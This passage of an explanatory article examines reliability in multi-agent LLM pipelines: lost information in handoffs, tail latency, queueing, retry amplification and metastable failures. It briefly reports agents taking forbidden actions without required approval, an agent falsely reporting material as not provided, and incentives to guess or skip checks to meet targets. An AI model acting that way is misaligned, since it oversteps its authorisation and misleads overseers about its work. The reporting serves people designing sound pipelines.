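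The ten-point difference from the best system is probably too high. The researchers identified that system by its results on the test patients, so luck helped it rank first. The 8% win rate doesn't have this weakness, because it covers all 25 other three-agent systems. The best-parts system beat two of them and scored 5.5 points below their median. A company that chose one of the 25 at random would almost certainly have done better than one that chose by component scores. The 25 comparisons are not independent, since the systems share eight models and the same patients, and two of the systems that beat the best-parts system did so by less than two points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain 23 losses.

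Other limits are harder to dismiss. All the patients came from one hospital and had one of four conditions. Working alone, o3-mini diagnosed 63.5% of them correctly while ordering almost no tests, so the patient histories revealed a lot about the diagnosis. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to what a current system would lose, but a loss could arise the same way wherever a team scores agents on input that they won't receive in the pipeline.

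### Failures that raise no error

Ordinary software often fails visibly at a bad handoff. If one program sends another a record with a missing field, the second program stops, and engineers can count the errors. A language model accepts almost any text and often fills the gap with a guess. This causes a silent failure, a wrong result that looks valid and raises no error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without a hard error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability because its later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantive evidence.

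*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces into 14 kinds. About 44% of the failures were faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles, about 32% were misalignment between agents, and about 24% were poor checking of the result. These are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often tasks fail. The traces also come from models that are now old. Two fixes tested in the study raised success by 9.4% and 15.6% but left many failures.

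Two of the 14 kinds of failure match the two sides of a handoff. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of failures, and withholding information for 0.85%. Cemri and colleagues' figure for withheld information could easily be too low, because a reader of a trace can see that nobody asked a question but can't spot an omission without knowing what the sender knew.

### Handoffs between newer models

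Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested handoffs with 56 small text games. The experimenter knew each game's hidden rules, which were short enough to fit in a 300-character note. In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models did worse in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had learned. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, reached the goal in 82% of the later rounds as a single agent and in 65% as a chain.

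Further variants showed where the loss came from. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, it did about as well as the agent that had played them, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. Most of it came from writing each note from the previous note. For each of the two strongest models, on the ten games where it lost most, letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss within the same 300 characters. Liu's explanation is that a rule may take several rounds to work out, and an agent that sees only one round doesn't know which observations to pass on. The games are artificial and the notes very short. With 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary notes also recovered most of the loss.

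*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well models build working AI applications. In one setup, an orchestrator delegates the programming to a coding agent that sees only what the orchestrator writes to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew the name of a field that the finished program needed but never passed it on. In one silent failure, the program looked for the field under another name, so it never read the contract it needed. Builds with this omission scored 0.18 on the compliance task, against 0.44 for the others, though weaker models omitted the name more often and would probably have scored lower anyway. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never made this omission.

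*AppSci-Bench* separates this loss from cases where the orchestrator never obtained the information and cases where the coding agent received it but still made a mistake. In the medical system, the diagnosing agent already had the full conversation, so a more faithful handoff would not have supplied the results of a scan that nobody had ordered.

A requirement can also be passed on in a handoff but no longer be treated as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, set up office tasks in which a reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. Another agent then wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, the requirement stopped working as a requirement in 76.7% of cases, and the third agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. It never did so when the handoff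 stated the requirement directly. The problem might have been smaller with different instructions, since the third agent was told to trust the handoff and not to let a mere warning stop it. The share of runs with handoffs that weakened the requirement ranged from 2.9% to 70.4% across models.

Together, these experiments suggest that the best current models now rarely omit details available to them when they hand off work, but still fail to pass on reasoning they have only partly completed. None of the experiments repeats the medical comparison with current models.

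### Stating what the next agent needs

The most direct remedy is to specify in writing what each handoff must contain. In the bug-fixing pipeline, the deployer could require the coder to list the changed files, any settings that must be on, and a way to confirm the fix. An ordinary program can reject a handoff with an empty field. The coder might still write "none" under settings when one is needed, but a false entry in a known field is easier to find than an omission.

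Sun and colleagues give the clearest evidence for this. They added four fields to 64 damaged handoffs, stating that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the statement that the action must stop also brought forbidden actions to zero, which suggests that this field accounts for most of the drop. However, the researchers filled in the fields from the correct source record, whereas in a real pipeline an agent has to fill them in and may get them wrong.

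Fixed fields seem to help less when the next agent has to continue unfinished work. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted coding agents partway through 75 software tasks and had other agents take over. Some successors received only the changed files, and others also received free-form notes, structured notes or the complete log. Structured notes did no better overall than free-form ones. Both cut the successor's steps by 20% to 46%, but for two of the three models the gain in solved tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. The complete log raised the share of tasks solved the most, by 6 to 15 percentage points. These were small open models, so a stronger successor might need less help.

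The extra text adds little overhead. The first prompt had a median of 7,200 characters with files only, 10,000 with structured notes and 87,000 with the complete log. Total token use still fell by 42% to 63% with any of the three, because successors spent fewer steps working out what had already happened. Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, which takes storage and reading time. Giving the writer more elaborate instructions, such as keeping a ledger of confirmed and open points, made almost no difference in Liu's games.

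The larger task is finding out what each agent needs, and models are unreliable at it. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write the instructions for teams of agents, and in one layout they sent two handoff instructions to the wrong role 23.7% and 26.6% of the time. They also left out background that a role needed, in prompts that looked clean. Engineers therefore have to write or check the requirements themselves, and revise them whenever a step changes. Where a detail must arrive exactly, such as a field name, a program should copy it across so that no agent can paraphrase it.

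Some requirements can't be fully specified in advance. For example, a rule that every suspected case of pancreatitis needs a scan is useful only if the agent gathering information suspects pancreatitis.

### A way to ask for more

When an agent receives work with something missing, it needs a way to return the work and say what is missing. The medical system had no such route. Its diagnosing agent tried to order tests, which was in effect a request for the missing information, but the system had no way to pass that request back. Bedi and colleagues didn't test the same three models with a way to return work, so the evidence that it would help is indirect. Gemini diagnosed 75.6% of patients correctly when it could order tests itself.

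Giving agents a way to message each other isn't enough, because they don't always use it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of systems built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent held private documents, could see a directory of the others and could message them. Whether an agent messaged another depended mostly on whether the task said that another agent had the missing documents. One agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert report "because not provided", although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. Others asked but submitted their work before the answer came. The agents represented different people or organisations, some with opposing interests, and the paper claims only that these failures occur, not how often. But several scenarios were cooperative, and an agent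 can forget to ask even when it has no conflict of interest.

The instructions should therefore say when an agent must ask and whom it should ask, and the orchestrator should hold the task until the answer arrives. This adds runs and delays some reports. If the coder returns 10% of plans once, the planner handles 1,100 jobs for every 1,000 reports. Shekkizhar and colleagues also saw agents repeat the same request after learning that the information was unavailable, sometimes without ever submitting anything. Handing the task to a person after one or two returns prevents such loops.

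The per-agent targets need to count returned plans separately from failures. If a returned plan counts as a failure for the coder, the coder can meet its 98% target more easily by guessing than by returning the plan. With a separate count, a rise in returns is also an early sign that the planner's output is getting worse.

### Testing agents in combination

Neither remedy identifies which models work well together. A company has to run them together to find out, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of three roles can use any of eight models, there are 512 possible systems, of which Bedi and colleagues tested 26. Five roles with three candidate models each allow 243 systems, and testing them all on 200 bug reports would take 48,600 full runs.

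Changing one agent at a time takes far fewer runs. The company starts with its current pipeline and tries the two alternatives for each role, which makes 11 systems and 2,200 runs. In the medical study, this would have exposed the weak gatherer immediately. But it can miss a pair of agents that do well only together. Small samples also make the results imprecise. With 200 reports, a success rate near 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction, and reducing that to two points takes about 860 reports. Using the same reports for every system makes the comparisons somewhat more precise.

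A team can use even fewer resources by testing the coder alone on faulty plans to learn how often it recovers from the planner's mistakes. The team removes something important from some of the planner's saved plans and counts how often the coder asks for the missing part, stops, or invents it. The same test on Gemini could have revealed the invented scans before anyone assembled the medical system. The team has to repeat the test whenever the planner's model or instructions change, because the saved plans no longer match what the coder will receive.

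Tests of the finished task can miss a damaged handoff when the next agent compensates for it. Sun and colleagues gave the same 64 damaged handoffs to an agent instructed to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to convey the requirement. A company that looked only at outcomes would consider this pipeline sound, and would discover the fault when it replaced that agent or gave the same handoff to another one. So it is worth having someone read a sample of handoffs even when the end-to-end success rate is good.

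## How one slow agent delays the whole task

An agent can deliver complete, correct work and still be late. When several agents work in parallel and the next step needs all their results, that step can't start until the slowest agent finishes. Most tasks can then run late even though every agent meets its own speed target.

### Waiting for every agent

*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) described this effect in Google's search and storage systems. These systems send parts of one request to many servers at once and wait for their answers, a pattern called fan-out. Suppose each server usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more 1% of the time. A request that needs 100 servers is fast only if all 100 are fast. If their delays are independent, the chance of that is 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of requests are slow. Even if only one response in 10,000 is slow, a request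 that needs 2,000 servers will be slow almost one time in five.

"The Tail at Scale" reports measurements from a real service that sends each request to many servers. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, was 10 milliseconds for one randomly chosen server and 140 milliseconds when waiting for all of them. Waiting for only the fastest 95% of servers took 70 milliseconds, so half of the wait was for the slowest 5%. Engineers call the response time of the slowest few percent of requests tail latency. When each request depends on many servers, tail latency also slows ordinary requests, and the median here rose from 1 millisecond for one server to 40 milliseconds for all of them.

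Suppose an orchestrator sends 20 research agents to study 20 suppliers and writes a report once they have all answered. Each agent finishes within ten minutes on 95% of its runs, exactly meeting its target. If the agents' delays are independent, all 20 finish in time for only 0.95^20, or 36%, of the reports, so 64% are late. For 95% of reports to be on time, each agent has to finish on time in 99.7% of its runs (the twentieth root of 0.95), which means being late about once in 390 runs instead of once in 20.

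This calculation assumes that the agents' delays are independent. As with failures, the company can't tell from each agent's figures how much the delays overlap. The share of late reports could be anywhere from 5%, if all 20 agents are always late together, to 100%, if no two are ever late together, so the company has to time the whole task to measure it.

In *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) measured response times in a tutoring system for university students. Three agents work on each question in parallel, using the lecture video, the student's code and the learning objectives, and a fourth merges their answers. The researchers replayed about 100 real questions with between one and 50 simultaneous users. With ten users on Google's standard model service, each of the three agents had a median time of about 3 seconds, but the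 median time for all three to finish was 4.0 seconds. On a priority service that cost 1.8 times as much per token, the slowest agent's median was 2.2 seconds and the parallel step took 2.4 seconds.

The extra wait was therefore about a second on the standard service and a fifth of a second on the priority one. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides conclude that a team running agents in parallel should reduce the variation in response times rather than the average. The priority service reduced both, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but the difference in the extra wait fits their explanation. They also found that the video agent was the slowest of the three in about half of all requests, whichever service they used, because it had to read lecture transcripts, and better infrastructure would not have changed that.

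Adding agents helps only if it shortens the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this measure for teams of research agents. Suppose an orchestrator takes 10 steps and sends out three agents in parallel, which take 5, 6 and 30 steps. The team does 51 steps of work, but the critical path is 40 steps. A fourth agent would shorten that path only if it took over part of the 30-step job. A common measure of speedup, total work divided by critical path, is 1.3 here. Adding a redundant agent that takes another 30 steps would raise it to 2.0, although the task would finish no sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore consider speedup alongside answer quality, critical path and token use.

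Parallel work saves time but not money. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose five model calls take as long as three in sequence, because three of them run at once. The five calls still cost about five times as much as one. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), parallel agents also use tokens to rediscover information the orchestrator already had and to reconcile incompatible outputs.

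### Agents that work one after another

In the bug-fixing pipeline the agents work in sequence, so the average time for the task is the sum of the agents' average times plus any waiting between them. The task can be late even if no single agent is slow. *Tail Scale*, a blog post, gives the example of 15 calls of 80 milliseconds each, which together take 1.2 seconds and miss a target of 250 milliseconds.

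Adding the agents' latency percentiles can overestimate or underestimate the same percentile for the whole pipeline. Suppose each of the five agents takes ten minutes on 10% of bugs and two minutes on the rest, independently of the others. Each agent's 95th percentile is then ten minutes, and the five add up to 50. But it is rare for several agents to be slow on the same bug, so the pipeline's 95th percentile is 26 minutes.

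Now suppose only 4% of each agent's runs are slow. The pipeline's 95th percentile is 18 minutes, because nearly one bug in five is delayed by at least one slow agent. Each agent's own 95th percentile is two minutes, so an engineer who saw only those five figures would expect ten minutes for the pipeline.

### Hedged and tied requests

Dean and Barroso argue that a large shared system can't eliminate every cause of delay, so it needs ways to tolerate slow parts. One is the hedged request, in which the system sends a request to one server and, if no answer arrives after a short delay, sends a copy to another server that holds the same data. It uses whichever answer comes first and cancels the other request. If the system waits for the 95th-percentile response time before sending the copy, it sends only about 5% more requests.

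In one of Google's tests, a program read 1,000 values from a BigTable database spread over 100 servers. Sending a second copy of any request still unanswered after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile time to read all the values from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, and increased the number of requests by 2%.

A tied request goes to two servers almost at once, and each copy identifies the other server. When one server starts work, it signals the other to drop its copy. This removes much of the time requests spend in a queue. In another BigTable test, on a mostly idle group of machines, tied requests cut median latency by 16% and 99.9th-percentile latency by nearly 40%, with less than 1% more disk use.

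Dean and Barroso say these techniques work only if the delays don't affect all copies at the same time. They add that the techniques best suit operations that don't make critical changes to stored data. Reading a value twice, for example, does no harm and takes very little extra work.

### Backup copies of agents

A slow database read is usually due to chance conditions at one server, but an agent may be slow because its task is hard, and then a copy would be slow too. The best evidence on how much of the delay is due to chance comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*. They ran three copies of the Magentic-One agent team on each of the 165 GAIA questions, took the first answer and stopped the other two. This was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as running a single team, depending on the difficulty of the questions, and solved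 about as many of them. A good part of the delay therefore came from the route a team happened to take.

The cost also rose, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. Five copies gave a speedup of 1.8 to 2.2 times, at 2.2 to 2.6 times the original cost. This is a much worse trade-off than the BigTable hedge, although the two results aren't directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues started all the copies at once and measured the total time for all questions rather than the tail. They also used GPT-4o, an old model.

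The company could save money by starting copies only of agents that are running late. Suppose 20% of its research agents are still working after six minutes, and the orchestrator starts a copy of each. If a copy has a 60% chance of finishing in the remaining four minutes, independently of the original, the share of agents that miss the ten-minute limit falls from 5% to 2%, and the share of late reports falls from 64% to 33%. The company has started 20% more runs and is still far from having 95% of reports on time. In BigTable, a copy sent after 10 milliseconds had plenty of time to finish before the original would have, but a copy of an agent that normally takes five minutes would normally finish too late if it started two minutes before the deadline.

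Copying a request saves almost no time if both attempts are waiting for the same overloaded part, and *Tail Scale* points out that the copy also adds to the load. This is a serious risk because agents in one company often call the same model through the same account.

Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, send copies of a step to different models and data-centre regions, adding copies until the estimated chance that at least one succeeds reaches a chosen level. On a benchmark of chart-drawing tasks, raising that level from 70% to 95% cut the share of failed steps from 1.87% to 0.17%, but used more tokens. The estimate assumes that the copies fail independently. The program also gives priority to the copy it ranks highest over the one that finishes first, so the experiment is stronger evidence about avoiding failures than about avoiding delays.

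Some agents cannot safely be run in duplicate because their actions have side effects. A second planner wastes tokens at worst, but a second deployer could overwrite the first one's release with a different version. Two coders can work safely if each has a separate copy of the files and the pipeline keeps only one result.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of isolation for a related purpose. It predicts a coding agent's next tool calls and runs them early in private copies of the files. It releases a result only after checking that the agent requested that call and that the files the call read are still current. It doesn't run actions early if it can't undo them. This made coding agents 1.27 to 1.35 times faster on three benchmarks.

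In the same study, tools such as compilers and test suites took an average of 9,315 seconds per run, more than two and a half hours, across 212 recorded runs of long coding tasks. Backup calls to the model don't shorten that time, which is a reason to look at tools before paying for more model calls.

Tied requests probably transfer less well to agents than hedged requests do. They reduce time spent in a queue, which helps most when the work takes a predictable time once it starts, but the length of an agent's run can vary a great deal.

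A backup copy is therefore most promising for an agent that only reads information, costs little to run, and varies widely in how long it takes to do the same task. The company can measure this variation using the same repeated runs that test whether the agent fails at random, if it also records how long each run takes.

### Finishing without the slowest agents

Sometimes the task doesn't need every result. Google's search systems occasionally answer before all the servers have responded, because the chance that any one server holds the best result is less than one in 1,000. Accepting an incomplete set of results from the 20 research agents, each late 5% of the time, would make the whole task late much less often.

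| Agents that must finish | Reports with those results in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 35.8% |
| Any 19 | 73.6% |
| Any 18 | 92.5% |
| Any 17 | 98.4% |

The company could meet a 95% target by accepting 17 of the 20 answers, without making any agent faster. But each research agent covers a different supplier, so the report might leave out three of them. Those three may also be the most important, since a supplier's complicated finances or long legal history could slow its agent down. The report should name the suppliers it leaves out, and the company should track how often that happens. Otherwise, it would be finishing more reports on time by hiding a loss of coverage. This option is mostly unavailable in the bug-fixing pipeline, because the deployer can't release a change that the coder hasn't finished.

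The orchestrator needs a deadline to stop waiting at the right moment. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system of research agents, the whole run has a time budget. At one checkpoint, the system waits until all tasks have ended and all agents are idle, or until a time limit expires (300 seconds by default). Each subagent is also limited to 200 turns.

A fixed time limit for each agent isn't enough to keep a sequence of agents on schedule. Suppose a bug report is due in 30 minutes and each agent may take up to ten. If the planner and the coder take ten minutes each and the tester takes seven, the reviewer starts with three minutes left but is still allowed ten. The orchestrator can prevent this by telling each agent when the whole task is due and how much time the later steps need. The reviewer can then fit its work to the time left by doing a shorter check or sending the report to a person. The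 orchestrator should also cancel work that can no longer finish in time, so that it doesn't use tokens and tools that other tasks need.

A deadline can encourage an agent to skip checks, so the company has to measure correctness and punctuality together. It also needs to count cancelled tasks as late, because otherwise cancelling slow tasks would improve its figures.

### Fast calls and slow tasks

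Companies that run language models often measure time to first token (the delay before the model starts to answer) and the time each later token takes. These figures matter to someone reading a chat reply as it appears. In the bug-fixing pipeline, the tester can't start until the coder has finished, so the coder's total time matters more than how soon its first token arrives. A task may also involve dozens of model calls, each of which can wait in a queue.

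*Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how scheduling each call separately can delay whole tasks. In its example, two long tasks and two short ones reach a server that can process two calls at a time. If the server takes calls in order of arrival, the tasks wait a total of 18 time units. Letting new calls interrupt long ones is a common improvement, but here the total stays at 18 because every new call from a long task gets top priority again and holds up a short task that has barely started. Giving priority to the tasks that have used the least computing time so far cuts the total to 12.

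Autellix uses this rule, and for tasks with parallel calls it goes by the longest chain of calls completed so far. At the same latency, it handled 4 to 15 times as many tasks as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Much of that gain came from comparing it with a basic version of vLLM that reprocessed text from earlier calls. Compared with a tuned version that avoided this, Autellix handled at most two to four times as many tasks, depending on the kind of work. At the same 95th or 99th percentile latency, it handled at most 1.7 times as many tasks as the better alternatives. The system later appeared at a 2026 conference as *Agentix*.

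In *HexAGenT*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler change, applying the first-come, first-served rule to whole tasks instead of single calls. They measured how long a deadline had to be for 95% of tasks to meet it, as a multiple of the time each task would take with the servers to itself. For one model on tool-use tasks, the multiple fell from 21.1 to 9.6. Across six combinations of models and tasks, it fell by 31% on average. On a mixture of different tasks, it fell only from 11.2 to 10.3, while their full system, which also chooses the most suitable machine for each call, reduced it to 3.5.

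*Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back some calls to the server when it is busy, so that an overdue task can still be moved ahead. Ordinary systems send each call as soon as it is ready and can't withdraw it afterwards. In a replay of 100 recorded software tasks under heavy load, the system cut the 95th percentile of task time from 1,986 seconds to 568. Releasing the held calls in order of arrival achieved much less, so most of the gain came from choosing the right task to advance. The system made no difference under light load. The size of the gain is uncertain because each result comes from a single run and the 95th percentile of 100 tasks depends on only a few of them.

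*Astraea* (2025) also cut task completion time, by up to 25.5%. *TOPAS* (2026) cut the 99th percentile by up to 49.4% on artificial workflows and by 26.6% on one set of tasks from an existing multi-agent system. Each team chose its own baselines and workloads, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which system is better. But several research groups, testing many kinds of work, have found that scheduling by task beats scheduling by call when the servers are busy.

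Most of these methods require control over the servers that run the model. A company that buys model calls from a provider can't change the provider's queue, but it can choose the order in which its own agents send calls. For the bug-fixing company, that could mean letting the reviewer finish a report that is nearly due before the planner starts a new one. The planner's speed figures would get worse, but more reports would arrive on time.

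## How throughput targets and retries overload shared parts

When several agents depend on one reviewer, model account or database, per-agent targets can lead them to overload it. A volume target adds work by pushing an agent to produce more, and a success target adds work by rewarding an agent for retrying. Putting the waiting tasks in a better order doesn't reduce the amount of work.

### A faster coder and a longer queue

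Suppose a larger company runs the same bug-fixing pipeline. Its reviewer can handle ten changes an hour on average, and its coder produces eight. The company gives the coder a volume target of 9.5 an hour, which the coder meets. The reviewer can still keep up, but the average time a change spends at review, including the wait, rises from half an hour to two hours.

These figures come from the simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

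average time at review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

When eight changes arrive an hour, the average time at review is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or half an hour. At 9.5 an hour, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two hours, and the average number of changes at review rises from four to 19. Queues form because changes arrive unevenly. The reviewer clears them in quiet periods, but it has very little spare time when 9.5 changes arrive an hour.

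The model assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). One reviewer takes one change at a time, no change leaves the queue before its review, and the pipeline has run long enough for the averages to settle. Real pipelines don't meet most of these assumptions. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average times would be 18 and 63 minutes. If the coder delivered its changes in bursts, the average times would be longer than the model predicts. When the load is this close to capacity, the averages take days to settle, so a one-day trial of the new target would probably understate the delay.

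Rework uses up the spare capacity even faster. If the reviewer sends back 10% of changes and the coder resubmits them, 9.5 new changes an hour require 10.6 reviews an hour, which is more than the reviewer can do. The reviewer can approve at most nine changes an hour, so the queue grows for as long as the coder produces more than nine new ones.

Both agents can still meet their targets. The reviewer will meet a speed target of, say, ten minutes per review if the company times only the review, not the wait before it. Without rework, users get 9.5 fixes an hour instead of eight, but each fix spends an extra hour and a half at review. That trade may be reasonable for minor bugs but bad for a fault in the payments code, and neither agent's target measures it.

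### Delivery speed and stability in practice

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), by Google Cloud's research programme DORA, draws on a June and July 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people who build software. People who had adopted AI more fully reported faster but less stable delivery than otherwise similar people. DORA measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. A year earlier, it had also found more instability with higher AI adoption, but slightly slower delivery.

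DORA found no sign that faster delivery with AI makes up for instability, as it might if teams that use AI also repair their mistakes sooner. AI adoption did not appear to reduce the harm instability does to products or its effect on people's burnout. More failed releases can eventually slow delivery too, for example if the company freezes releases until it has the failures under control.

A survey like this can show that two things go together across many companies, but not that one causes the other, and DORA describes its results as comparisons, not proven effects. Teams under pressure to ship quickly might both use more AI and break more releases. The answers are also respondents' own assessments at a single point in time. 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode, where it works with little supervision, so the survey mostly describes people with AI assistants. DORA hypothesizes that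 AI makes changes larger and that larger changes are harder to review, which would fit the queueing example.

In May 2026 DORA published a report on the return on investment from AI. According to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a drop in productivity over the first one to three months before output climbs. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% in the report's financial model. This figure is weaker evidence than a measurement, so it adds little to the survey.

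Records of what teams did are more useful here. CircleCI, which sells software that builds and tests code changes, analysed more than 28 million runs of that software. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reports that average throughput rose 59%, with almost all of the gain going to the top teams. In October, the company's newsletter reported in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) that daily activity on unfinished changes had grown 40% since the first quarter, yet most teams weren't shipping any faster. CircleCI's customers aren't a random sample, and the company sells a remedy, but the pattern is still what one would expect if writing code had sped up and reviewing it hadn't.

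### How retries multiply

An agent can protect its own success rate by retrying failed calls to a model, tool or database. This works well when failures are rare and random. The table shows what happens if an agent makes up to four attempts and failures are independent.

| Attempts that fail | Average calls per request | Requests that fail in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | about 1 in 6 million |
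| 10% | 1.11 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 6.25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 100% |

When 10% of attempts fail, the agent still succeeds nearly every time, but it makes 11% more calls. When the database is overloaded and rejects everything, the agent sends it four times the usual load and still fails. The agent's final success rate is also a poor early warning, because it hardly changes while the failure rate of single attempts rises from 2% to 10%. Recording how often the first attempt succeeds would reveal that rise.

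Retries multiply when several layers of a system all make them. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's first SRE book, gives an example in which a request passes through three layers of software to reach a database, and each layer makes up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded, one user action can cause 64 attempts on it (4 × 4 × 4). A multi-agent system can easily have three similar layers: a tool that retries its database query, an agent that calls the tool again, and an orchestrator that reruns the agent. The team responsible for each layer may consider four attempts sensible.

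Even one layer of retries can make a small overload keep growing without any further rise in demand. In another of Google's examples, a simplified one, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which the callers send again a second later along with the next 10,100. The server now receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 300 a second after that.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

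Sometimes the overload continues after the original problem has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern metastable failure and described it in general terms. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) extended that account and looked for real cases.

In an example from the slides for the 2022 paper, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, so requests begin to time out and callers send them again, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and callers keep retrying. Huang and colleagues describe the overload as permanent even though its trigger has gone.

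The framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the service to recover from any temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, the service works normally until a large enough trigger comes along. In the metastable failure state, a feedback loop such as retrying keeps it overloaded. Huang and colleagues prove that a service is stable if its normal load is below

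normal capacity / greatest possible amplification.

If each request can go out twice, a service with a capacity of 1,000 is certain to recover only at loads below 500. With four attempts the limit is 250, and with three layers of four attempts it is about 16. Above the limit, whether the service fails depends on how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. A service running at 70% of capacity can be far into the vulnerable state, even though that load looks safe on an ordinary chart. Companies often accept this risk because running at low load is expensive.

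Heavy load can also reduce a service's capacity. During a load test at Twitter, longer queues filled memory, so the service spent more time clearing memory and less on requests, which lengthened the queues further. The success rate stopped falling only after engineers removed enough load, and it then stayed below the service's objective for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

Huang and colleagues looked for other cases in hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including the one at Twitter and at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. About 45% of the triggers were existing bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days.

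These shares describe a selected group. The researchers searched for signs such as amplified work and the deliberate removal of load, so you would expect both to be common in what they found. Some reports were also too vague to classify with confidence. The study shows that the mechanism causes severe outages at well-run companies, but not what share of all outages it causes. None of the cases involved AI agents.

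Brooker (2021) praised the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineering and operations research had long known of such problems. Their presence in other fields is some reason to expect the mechanism in agent systems too, because it requires only a shared part with limited capacity and callers that add work when that part slows down. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, say testing for it is difficult because there are too many combinations of conditions to test without first narrowing them down. They use queueing models and simulations to do this.

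### Limiting retries, load and unfinished work

The usual advice is to wait longer before each retry and add some randomness, so that callers don't all retry at once. This spreads retries out but doesn't limit their number. A retry budget sets that limit. Google's example allows 60 retries a minute in one process (a running copy of a program), after which failed requests are not retried. If a company runs 50 agents as separate processes, that allows 3,000 retries a minute against the same database, so agents that share a database need to share a budget. A company could also cap retries at 10% of first attempts. Retries could then raise the load by at most a tenth, and the service with a capacity of 1,000 would be safe up to about 909 requests a second instead of 250.

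Google also recommends deciding which layer should retry. If only the tool next to the database retries, the worst case falls from 64 attempts to four. The agent and the orchestrator then report more failures, which may put them below their own targets even though the system as a whole is safer.

Load shedding means refusing some work so that the rest can succeed. A service should refuse early, before it has done much work on a request. Once servers have begun to crash, a small reduction in load isn't enough. In Google's example, a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before it can recover. In the bug-fixing pipeline, it makes sense to refuse new reports before abandoning a change that is ready for release, because four agents have already worked on that change. The refused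 reports still count against the end-to-end target.

A circuit breaker is a program that counts failed calls to a shared part. After a set number of failures, it stops passing calls on and returns an error immediately. After a pause, it lets a trial call through and resumes normal service if that call succeeds. Failing quickly matters because waiting requests use up capacity. Google describes a service that has 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time, and normally needs 100 of them. When some data becomes unavailable, 5% of requests stop completing, and each one holds a thread until its deadline 100 seconds later. Those requests would need 5,000 threads, so the service runs out and about 80% of all requests fail. A circuit breaker for the unavailable data would limit the failures to the original 5%, but one for the whole database would also block requests for data that is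 still available.

The same company can avoid overloading its reviewer by limiting unfinished work. If the coder pauses whenever ten changes are at review, the queueing model predicts that the coder will be idle about 7% of the time. The pipeline will finish 8.8 changes an hour, 10% more than at the start, and each change will spend about half an hour at review, almost no longer than at the start. However, the coder will miss its volume target of 9.5 changes an hour.

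The limit doesn't add review capacity. If customers do report 9.5 bugs an hour, a growing backlog will form in front of the coder instead. The backlog is easier to manage there because the company can reorder or refuse reports before the coder starts work on them. But only a faster reviewer or a second one will clear it.

### When a retry is a new plan

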